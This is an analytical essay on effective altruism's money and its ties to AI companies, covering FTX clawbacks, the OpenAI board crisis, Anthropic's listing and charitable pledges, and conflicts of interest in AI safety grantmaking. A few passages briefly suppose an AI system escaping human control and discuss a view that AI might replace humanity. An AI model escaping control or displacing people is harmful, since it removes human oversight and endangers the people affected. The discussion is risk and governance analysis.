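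A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on June 12, 2026 (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). He had applied for a presidential pardon that week.

Bankman-Fried's largest payment to an AI organization was FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold the stake of about 8 percent in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, long before Anthropic's stock market debut would have made it worth far more. The profit of roughly $800 million was about four times the total the Future Fund had promised.

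Partly because of such sales, the estate promised to repay most customers at least the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022. But they went without the money for more than two years and missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices. Bankman-Fried had gambled their deposits without permission and one of the gambles happened to pay off, so the recovery doesn't show that the deposits had been safe.

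### What grantees faced

The Fund often paid grants in installments, and grantees would not receive the remaining ones. The estate could also demand back money the Fund had already paid, which is known as a clawback.

American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover money that a company gave away in the two years before its bankruptcy if the company was insolvent at the time or made the gift to defraud its creditors. State laws can cover a longer period. A supplier who sold FTX computers at a fair price could keep the payment, because FTX got something of equal value. A charity usually gives its donor nothing of equal value, so it may have to return a gift even if it accepted the money in good faith. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX went bankrupt, so every grant it had paid fell within the two-year period.

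Suppose a researcher had been promised $100,000, had received $60,000 and had spent $40,000 of that on rent and computing. The unpaid $40,000 would never come. If the estate then demanded the $60,000 back, the researcher would have only $20,000 left to repay it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, was in a better position because it had spent little of the $1.25 million it received. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally. It set the money aside and returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC acknowledged that the decision was easy for a group with other donors, and that the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

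During the trial, the journalist Nover reported that the estate's lawyers were considering whether they could recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. The collapse also affected Bankman-Fried's grantees outside the Fund. Another of his foundations put on hold the payments due to the investigative newsroom ProPublica in April 2023 and April 2024, and ProPublica's leaders promised staff that they would find the money elsewhere.

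Effective Ventures, the shared name of two charities, one British and one American, had the largest problem. The charities were the legal home of about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of those projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they had been spending Effective Ventures' unrestricted funds, which it had not yet committed to any project.

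Effective Ventures' two charities settled with the FTX estate for an amount equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* puts the FTX money involved at $26.8 million, which matches the combined settlement. The British charity's part was $4,246,503, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024) by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales.

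Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost funding. Stern announced the offer on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. The offer kept some projects alive but also made AI safety more dependent on a single grantmaker.

### Did the movement's leaders ignore warnings?

TIME reported that at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Beckstead and Karnofsky also heard complaints. The people who complained said Bankman-Fried lied, resisted ordinary accounting, had relationships with subordinates, and had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner after agreeing to hold 40 percent.

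Nobody warned the leaders of a crime, and the former employees told TIME that they had seen no proof of lawbreaking and had not imagined a fraud on this scale, which prosecutors say began in 2019. The leaders also had a reason to treat the dispute as a quarrel between founders, since some distrusted Mac Aulay, who had complained most, because of disagreements from her time at the Centre. According to emails that TIME saw, one effective altruist raised the matter with MacAskill, who dismissed it as "rumor".

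MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an outside investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Effective Ventures had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000. Effective Ventures published the conclusion but not the details, partly to protect confidential interviews and its legal position.

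That conclusion does not fully address the question TIME raised, because someone can dismiss good reasons for caution without knowing about a fraud.

The Charity Commission examined how the British charity had protected its assets and managed conflicts of interest, so its inquiry did not settle the matter either. It concluded that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. But two trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also had roles at the FTX Foundation or the Future Fund, and it was not always clear which organization they were acting for. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022. The Commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and both later resigned as trustees. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That description is fair but leaves out the weaknesses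 in governance.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the warnings should have mattered. Suppose that 2 percent of very rich new donors are running a serious fraud, and that complaints like those about Alameda, followed by the departure of half the staff, are ten times as common among fraudulent donors as among honest ones. The warnings would raise the odds of fraud from 2:98 to 20:98, or a probability of about 17 percent. Someone who heard them could reasonably have thought that Bankman-Fried was probably honest, but a 17 percent chance of fraud is far too high to justify making him the public face of a movement.

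*Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, an essay on the collapse, similarly argues that the leaders could not have known FTX would fail but had every incentive to ignore warnings. By TIME's count, the Fund gave about $33 million, or about a fifth of the $160 million, to organizations connected to MacAskill. Some of these organizations would have been good candidates for any longtermist funder. Still, the sum helps explain why a former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

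The charge is therefore well supported if it means that leaders gave too little weight to serious warnings. No one has produced evidence that they knew of the fraud, and TIME noted that nobody had accused them of a crime.

### Did the movement lend him a good name?

Effective altruists helped Bankman-Fried before he had money to give. People familiar with Alameda's start told TIME that without the movement's donors, he would have needed months to raise close to as much and would never have gotten such favorable terms. The movement also supplied employees who joined because they expected the profits to go to charity.

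Leaders of effective altruism kept promoting Bankman-Fried after the warnings about him. In 2022 MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. That year he also offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" FTX also used Bankman-Fried's reputation for altruism in its advertising. One advertisement showed his photograph beside a statement that he was in crypto to make the biggest global impact for good.

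Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, accuses the movement of giving cover to reckless ways of getting rich. Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, wrote the commentary in December 2026, just after Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. The exchange with Musk supports her point, since MacAskill was lending his credibility to Bankman-Fried after several people had warned him about Bankman-Fried.

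It is harder to say how much this contributed to customers' losses. Famous venture capital firms also invested in FTX, and celebrities appeared in its advertisements. Nobody has measured how many customers deposited money because Bankman-Fried was a philanthropist, and most cryptocurrency traders probably cared more about fees. The movement helped most at the beginning, when a few donors and recruits made Alameda possible.

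### Did the movement's reasoning lead to the fraud?

Some critics argue that Bankman-Fried simply applied the movement's ideas. If only expected value matters, a large enough benefit can justify any risk, and perhaps any theft. Their best-known evidence is a 2022 interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling everything of value on Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it all. Bankman-Fried said he would play and, with some qualifications, keep playing.

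The same bet can be worked out for a charitable fund. Each round multiplies the fund's expected size by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a donor who cares only about expected dollars will always play again:

| Rounds | Expected size of the fund | Chance that anything is left | Size if anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 times the stake | 51% | 2 times |
| 5 | 1.10 times | 3.5% | 32 times |
| 10 | 1.22 times | 0.12% | 1,024 times |

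After ten rounds, the expected value is 22 percent higher than the stake, but the bettor has only about a 1 in 840 chance of holding 1,024 times the stake and otherwise has nothing left to give.

This is justified by expected value reasoning only if every dollar does as much good as the last. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that in fields such as AI risk, ten times the money would do about twice as much good. If that holds at every scale, doubling a fund makes it do about 1.23 times as much good. Betting the whole fund once would then leave 0.51 × 1.23, or about 0.63, of the good it was expected to do, a loss of more than a third.

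The donor could still bet a small part of the fund. On Karnofsky's guess, the best stake is about 3 percent. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for gamblers and investors who want their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets, gives a similar answer. For a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, the rule is to risk the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

Share to bet = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02

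Someone who bets 2 percent each time and loses ten rounds in a row still has about 82 percent of the fund.

Altruists have a reason to take more risk than ordinary investors. A second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first, but a cause that already receives $1 billion can use both about equally well. A small donor to such a cause can therefore be nearly neutral about risk. This argument did not apply to Bankman-Fried, who was offering up to $1 billion a year to fields that had never received that much.

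He was also gambling with other people's money, and diminishing returns do not explain why that was wrong. Suppose he secretly bets $1 of a customer's deposit at the same odds. If he wins, he puts the dollar back and gives another to charity. If he loses, the customer loses $1. If a dollar given to charity counts as much as a dollar the customer loses, the expected gain is $0.51 − $0.49, or 2 cents. That gain disappears if each loss causes more than about 4 cents of other harm, for example by making people afraid to trust banks or charities.

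But many effective altruists think a dollar given to the best charities does perhaps 100 times as much good as a dollar in a rich person's account. By that estimate, the bet looks excellent unless each loss does more than $100 of other harm. Stealing the dollar and giving it away without betting would look even better. Anyone who reasons this way needs either a firm rule against stealing or a very high estimate of the damage that stealing does.

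Leading effective altruists had endorsed such limits before the collapse. The Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles included a commitment to honesty and ordinary rules of good conduct. In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, MacAskill wrote that history is full of people "doing bad things while believing they were doing good", and urged readers not to do the same. Bankman-Fried hosted the dinner to celebrate the book. Although the movement had published the right rule, no one was in a position to check whether its richest donor followed it.

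The evidence about Bankman-Fried's motives is mixed. Ellison testified at the trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think utilitarianism could justify rules against lying and stealing. If she was right, he had rejected limits that other effective altruists accepted. But she was a cooperating witness hoping for a shorter sentence. In messages to a journalist soon after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, though he later disputed that interpretation. He also used customers' money to cover Alameda's losses and buy political influence, as ordinary fraudsters do.

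Effective altruism's ideas did not lead naturally to fraud. The strongest evidence comes from Alameda in 2018, where the managers who tried to remove Bankman-Fried shared his philosophy and had joined for the same reasons, yet objected to his accounting within months. But the movement's ideas gave a reckless person an unusually good excuse, and they may have made his colleagues slower to doubt him.

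### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and received a two-year prison sentence. On July 13, 2026, she began a trial period at Manifund, the regranting platform, and on August 10 she became a full-time employee. For two months she published articles and helped users under the name Carol. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed her identity on September 11.

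Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, gave personal and practical reasons. He felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had provided early money for his previous company and paid for the conference where he met his wife. He believes in redemption, and wrote that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence. He also said she was useful, since a tool she had built to compare Manifund's records with its transactions had found several errors worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

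Commenters quickly objected. Cate Hall called the decision "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to damage Manifund and other effective altruist organizations. Another commenter pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal, that building such a tool is a basic skill for the job, and that Chen had not said whether he considered anyone else. Two months later, Jacobin used the "considerable uproar" over the appointment to illustrate its criticism of the movement.

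Ellison's conviction should not bar her from every job, and an employer who gives former prisoners a chance does some good. But Manifund handles other people's donations, and her crime was financial. Chen pointed to Manifund's public code, data and accounts, which let outsiders check her work. Limits on her access to money, such as requiring someone else to approve each payment, would have answered the objection more directly, but his announcement did not describe any.

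The pseudonym is harder to defend. Manifund asks donors to trust it because it is open, but while the pseudonym was in use, donors who might have objected to Ellison's role could not take it into account. Ellison explained that she had not wanted a public announcement before she knew whether she would keep the job, which is understandable. Chen apologized for what he called a minor deception but still thought it had been right.

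### Donor checks and what they would have caught

Effective Ventures changed most of its leadership and rules after the collapse. It hired chief executives, lawyers and experienced finance staff, and within a few years every member of both boards was new. Board members and chief executives had to declare conflicts of interest. Projects could no longer spend money freely before it arrived, and staff who reported misconduct had better protection. The two boards eventually decided to close the charities and turn their projects into independent organizations, so that one project's bad donor could not endanger the others.

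It also began to check the background of anyone who gave or seemed likely to give more than $50,000. It kept a list of people whose money it would refuse and gave more weight to judgments of character, even without evidence of a crime. In at least one case a project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process.

None of these changes would have been likely to expose the fraud, but several would have reduced the damage:

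| Change | Likely effect if it had existed in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Search of legal records and past reports of misconduct | Little, because he had no record of fraud |
| More weight on character | The warnings from 2018 could have led the charity to refuse his money or keep its distance |
| Declared conflicts of interest | Other trustees would have known earlier who also worked for the donor |
| No spending of promised money | A smaller hole in the budget after the collapse |
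| Separate charities | Clawback claims against one project would not have threatened the rest |

Even a financial audit might have missed the scheme. Accounting firms audited FTX's 2021 accounts without uncovering it, and a charity can rarely demand more access to a donor's company than professional investors get. Mac Aulay and her colleagues knew things that no database contained. Their information reached the right people in 2018, so the useful reform would have been a requirement to record such complaints and have someone with no stake in the donor's money judge them.

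A charity can also protect itself without deciding whether a donor is honest, by limiting how much of its budget comes from one person, hiring only with money it has already received, and keeping a reserve after an unusually large gift from someone newly rich. ARC could return its grant because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. These precautions slow growth, which is hard to accept for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but hiring researchers on a promised grant saves no time if the group has to dismiss them months later.

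## Working with AI companies and depending on their wealth

A funder that wants AI companies to be safer can stay outside them and pay for independent research, tests and public criticism. It can also work from inside a company by giving it money, taking a seat on its board or encouraging careful people to work there. Insiders see unreleased models and can influence decisions before they are final, but only at one company, and they may come to share its interests. Outsiders are freer to object, though they often learn of a decision only after the company has carried it out.

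Effective altruists have tried to make AI safer from both inside and outside AI companies. Some also bought or earned shares in Anthropic, which are now worth so much that they may fund a large part of the outside work.

### The OpenAI grant and the board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, at $10 million a year for three years. This was more than five times what it had given to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI the year before. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work.

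Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. But its $30 million was nearly a quarter of all donations to the nonprofit, which came to about $130 million by OpenAI's later account. The grant had looked minor at first because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in pledges. It therefore helped to build the laboratory as well as buying a voice on the board.

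The grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This gave readers reason to discount Open Philanthropy's judgment, but the page included no second opinion from someone without such ties. The conflict of interest grew after the grant, when Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky and then took a job at OpenAI while he sat on its board.

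Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had quit OpenAI to start Anthropic. During his term, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The board's discussions are private, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions would have been worse without him.

### The 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board kept legal control of the business, and on November 17, 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, two of whom had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. The other two who voted for his removal were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

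More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal at risk. Within five days he was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

Longterm Wiki's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy, effective altruism*, a summary of a Semafor article, presents the crisis as a clash between directors aligned with effective altruism and a leader who wanted growth, which is only partly right. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman on their own. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, found that the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary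 of the review. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they are told about it, even if they have no objection to a particular product.

The crisis showed that a board seat may give a funder little influence once a company is valuable. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees, most of whom stood to gain from its growth. Reuters also reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined, but people who already suspected that a small circle controlled AI safety now had another reason to think so.

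### How effective altruism is tied to Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the three friends Karnofsky relied on for technical advice in 2016, are among Anthropic's seven founders. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. The center, now called Macroscopic Ventures, funds AI safety as well. FTX supplied most of the money in the next round. These investors mattered most when Anthropic was small. By the time it went public, its largest private investors reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and well-known venture capital firms.

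Several people have also held roles in both the movement's institutions and Anthropic's. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's first board while working at Open Philanthropy. Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help choose its directors. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policies.

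Torres concludes that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" and counts Dario Amodei among the very first effective altruists. Amodei did sign the Giving What We Can pledge early and worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 essay on expected value. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes Anthropic's newly rich staff as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight", or people who are at least curious about the movement.

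Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism and thought it somewhat outdated. Her brother Dario criticized "doomerism" in a January 2026 essay, complaining that some people think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The siblings have a political reason to distance themselves from effective altruism, since Forlini reports that the Trump administration has attacked it for promoting AI "doom". They may also have sincerely moved away from it, as many early members did.

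A grantmaker whose friend or spouse owns Anthropic stock has a conflict of interest, whether or not that person identifies as an effective altruist. "EA organization" fairly describes the circle that started Anthropic, but it is a poor description of the current business. Most of the company's 5,300 employees had no part in this history, and its customers and largest investors have no evident commitment to the movement.

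### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and eventually led a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, especially about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that sets out that character. A philosopher at a university could publish a better version of that document, but an employee can persuade colleagues to use it, and the change then affects everyone who talks to Claude.

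Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company has a 20 percent chance of building the first AI system powerful enough to escape human control, and that such a system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safety team that cut the second figure to 8 percent at its own company would lower the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points (0.2 × 2). A law that forced the same precautions on every company would lower it by 2 points. Work outside the company would then be the better investment only if it raised the chance of passing the law by more than 20 percentage points.

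By this calculation, working inside an AI company is better if laws are hard to pass or one company is far ahead, while working outside is better if the company would have hired someone equally careful anyway. The calculation leaves out the harm a safety team may do by making its employer look more responsible than it is, or by helping it build more powerful systems.

Objecting is also expensive for employees. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists exposed it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, quit in protest two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. More than 100 million people read his post about resigning within a day.

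Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies and timed his exit with help from an effective altruist network. Goertzel develops AI himself and presents this account as his own reconstruction. Even if he is right about the planning, Coxon still gave up the shares. Employees who share Coxon's fears and stay are harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell who is improving the company and who is waiting for their stock.

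### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026. Its shares could produce charitable gifts in three ways.

Anthropic's founders have made the largest pledge. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish together own about 1.69 billion shares, and each has pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy. That comes to 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much to give at a time, or to whom.

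Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund could support nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI. Its board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in the share price above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported as $83. If the price reached $124.50 and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would be worth about 2.1 times as much as at the offering. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund is a corporate giving program and cannot serve as an independent check on the company.

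The most generous part is Anthropic's match for its employees' gifts, in which roughly half of them take part. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. A gift of 1,000 shares, worth $83,000, therefore becomes $332,000 if it comes from an early employee and $166,000 if it comes from a newer one. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add $53 billion. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must belong to employees who get the three-to-one match.

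Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the new shares dilute theirs. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that, before the listing, Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

None of this money can move quickly. Most employees have to wait up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, unless first-quarter results trigger an earlier release. The founders may have to wait a year for most of their shares. Many donors will use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

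The gifts also won't weaken the founders' control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own will hold a special share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A founder remains a member of that company by keeping 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the offering (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). A founder could therefore give away 98 percent of those shares and still help decide how to vote the special share.

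Charities will gain wealth but very little control over the company. Anthropic pays the match in non-voting stock, though if a charity sells that stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the buyer generally receives ordinary voting shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also found two contracts among the filing's exhibits that permanently give Dario Amodei the right to vote shares owned by two charitable holders.

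The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### What a fall in the share price would do

Because the promises are in shares, their value rises and falls with the market. The founders' pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private price before the offering, and $112 billion less than a month later. The table shows how two possible falls in the share price would affect the value of all the promised stock, using TechCrunch's estimate for the employees' portion.

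| Promised stock, in billions of dollars | At $83 a share | After a 50% fall | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 112.2 | 56.1 | 22.4 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70.3 | 35.1 | 14.1 |
| Employees' pledges and match | 66.4 | 33.2 | 13.3 |
| Total | 248.9 | 124.4 | 49.8 |

The founders might also respond to a fall in the share price by giving less. Their holdings average $20 billion each at the offering price, so a founder who gave away 80 percent would keep $4 billion. If the price fell by 80 percent, the whole holding would be worth $4 billion. A founder who still wanted to keep $4 billion would then have nothing to give, and the pledge would allow this because it is revocable.

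If the promised stock fell 80 percent, it would still be worth $50 billion, a great deal for a small field. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, an essay hostile to the movement, puts the combined giving of six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion in 2025. The stock could fund giving at that rate for 40 years after such a fall, or for almost 200 years at the offering price. But no one has promised a particular share of it to AI safety. If AI safety received 1 percent, the same fall would cut that amount from about $2.5 billion to $500 million, roughly what the field's main philanthropic funders gave in 2025.

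Chen asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely such a crash is within two years. One reported that Claude had put it at 10 percent and would have guessed higher if anything. Investors already account for this risk in the share price, so a donor has no reason to discount the expected value of a pledge for it again. But a research group has to pay salaries in the year of the crash, when the pledge would be worth less than its expected value.

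Having several donors protects a laboratory less if they all own AI stock. Suppose a laboratory has five donors, and each has a 10 percent chance of stopping within two years. The chance that all five stop is 1 in 100,000 if their chances are independent, but 1 in 10 if the only cause is a collapse in AI shares that makes all of them stop. Donors who own no AI stock may also be at risk, since some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy.

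Another commenter replied that funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled, because the danger would be further away. This is a good reason to worry less about the total, but it doesn't apply if Anthropic falls for some reason other than slow progress. In Chen's own example, a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival's chatbot. Donors would then lose their money while another company kept advancing the technology.

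### Who pays for bad news about AI companies

OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate the Hugging Face breach, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. If Anthropic and OpenAI both complete their listings, Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, several times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

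The comparison fits the groups' budgets, since groups like Redwood could grow quickly while AI shares rise and have to dismiss people when they fall. But it also points to a conflict of interest over what the groups find. Suppose a researcher funded by Anthropic's staff discovers a dangerous flaw in Claude, and the news lowers Anthropic's share price by 1 percent. The stock promised to charity would lose about $2.5 billion in total, several times what the main philanthropic funders spent on AI safety in 2025. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible could then sincerely argue that publishing the result would cost charity more than it was worth.

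Few donors would express this pressure so bluntly. More often it would affect which questions seem worth funding, or how much evidence a reviewer demands before believing something bad about a company where friends work. It would also be hard to detect, because a rejected proposal for a critical study looks much like any other rejection.

Some evidence suggests that not everyone with ties to AI wealth stays silent about AI companies. Mowshowitz has evaluated grants for Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, yet he accuses Anthropic of playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety when addressing investors. But he has a large readership and paying subscribers, so he is freer to criticize than a young researcher whose next salary depends on one grant.

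Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna took a step to reduce the conflict. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 they had moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. A rise in Anthropic's share price will therefore no longer make them richer through that stake. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, a higher price would give it more money for causes they may care about. Outsiders cannot check how much their philanthropy could still gain without knowing which nonprofit holds the stock and whether it has sold any.

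### The charge that the movement cannot restrain the industry

Williams argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to lead the effort to restrain them. He also thinks effective altruists are too willing to let AI systems replace humanity. These two claims need different evidence.

The case that effective altruism is close to AI companies rests on the movement of people and money between them. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, so some of them joined AI companies. The companies made them rich, and they are now giving money to groups, many run by other effective altruists, that study and criticize AI companies. Someone who works at these companies, or gives or receives this money, can be honest and still find a ban on building superhuman AI harder to support than an outsider would. A ban would reduce the value of the companies' shares, end friends'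 projects and cut the budgets of the charities that this money supports.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up the development of better AI. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry did too. A movement that depends on Anthropic's success has an incentive to accept this argument without testing whether the company could do more alone without falling behind.

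These ties give effective altruists a motive to go easy on AI companies, but do not prove that they always do. Toner and McCauley helped to dismiss the head of the most prominent AI company in the world, and Coxon gave up his stock to denounce the industry. Some members of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, want AI development stopped, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

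The other part of the charge is about values. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. If only total happiness matters, and AI systems could be happy, then a future with vast numbers of happy machines could count as better than one with people in it. Some philosophers accept that conclusion.

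The extreme view that machines should replace people does not follow from MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which leaves room for many moral views. Most longtermists who fund AI safety say their purpose is to prevent human extinction. To show that Hendrycks's fear is realistic, a critic would need evidence that people with real authority at the companies hold the extreme view and let it guide their decisions. The belief that AI systems might deserve moral consideration is much more common and does not imply that machines should replace people.

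Hendrycks has himself advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic, for a token salary of $1. His Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, publishes AI Frontiers, where both essays appeared. These ties show how few prominent people in the field could pass a strict test of independence, but they don't refute either essay.

Companies can also use accusations about money to avoid criticism. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders have promoted the claim that warnings about AI are a paid influence campaign, and that these insiders have their own reasons for wanting AI unregulated. He accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too. Readers should test each side's claims by asking who would lose money if they were true and whether someone without a stake can check them.

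In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests why people who agree that AI is dangerous reach opposite conclusions about working with Anthropic. If careful operations and sincere concern are enough to make powerful AI safe, the company is well placed to succeed and deserves help. If the problem is much harder, being better than its rivals is not good enough, and the movement's closeness to Anthropic is a serious mistake even if nobody involved has been dishonest.

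### Reducing the dependence

Recusal is the simplest safeguard. A grantmaker who owns shares in an AI company, or whose partner does, takes no part in decisions about groups that evaluate that company or its competitors. This works well for one investigator in a large organization but less well for a chief executive, because the staff who decide instead still report to the executive and know the executive's views.

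The field is also small. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. If 45 people directed $1 billion, each would handle about $22 million. With so few grantmakers, strict recusal could leave nobody who understands a proposal and has no connection to it. Funders would then have to train more grantmakers or pay outside reviewers from universities and government.

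Donors can reduce their exposure to a crash by selling their shares when the lockup ends. Suppose the price is equally likely to double or to fall by 80 percent. Keeping the shares then has an expected gain of 10 percent in dollars. But if Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns is right, doubling a fund increases the good it does by only about 23 percent, while losing 80 percent reduces it by about 38 percent. The expected good falls by roughly 8 percent, so the donor should sell at least part of the holding.

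Some effective altruists favor keeping AI shares for a reason this calculation leaves out. AI companies will probably be most valuable when AI is advancing fastest, which may also be when safety research is most urgent. A fund that holds their stock would have more to spend then. This strategy, called mission hedging, makes sense for a reserve meant for an emergency, but it is a bad way to finance a laboratory's payroll. It also gives the funder a direct interest in the success of the companies whose conduct it wants to examine.

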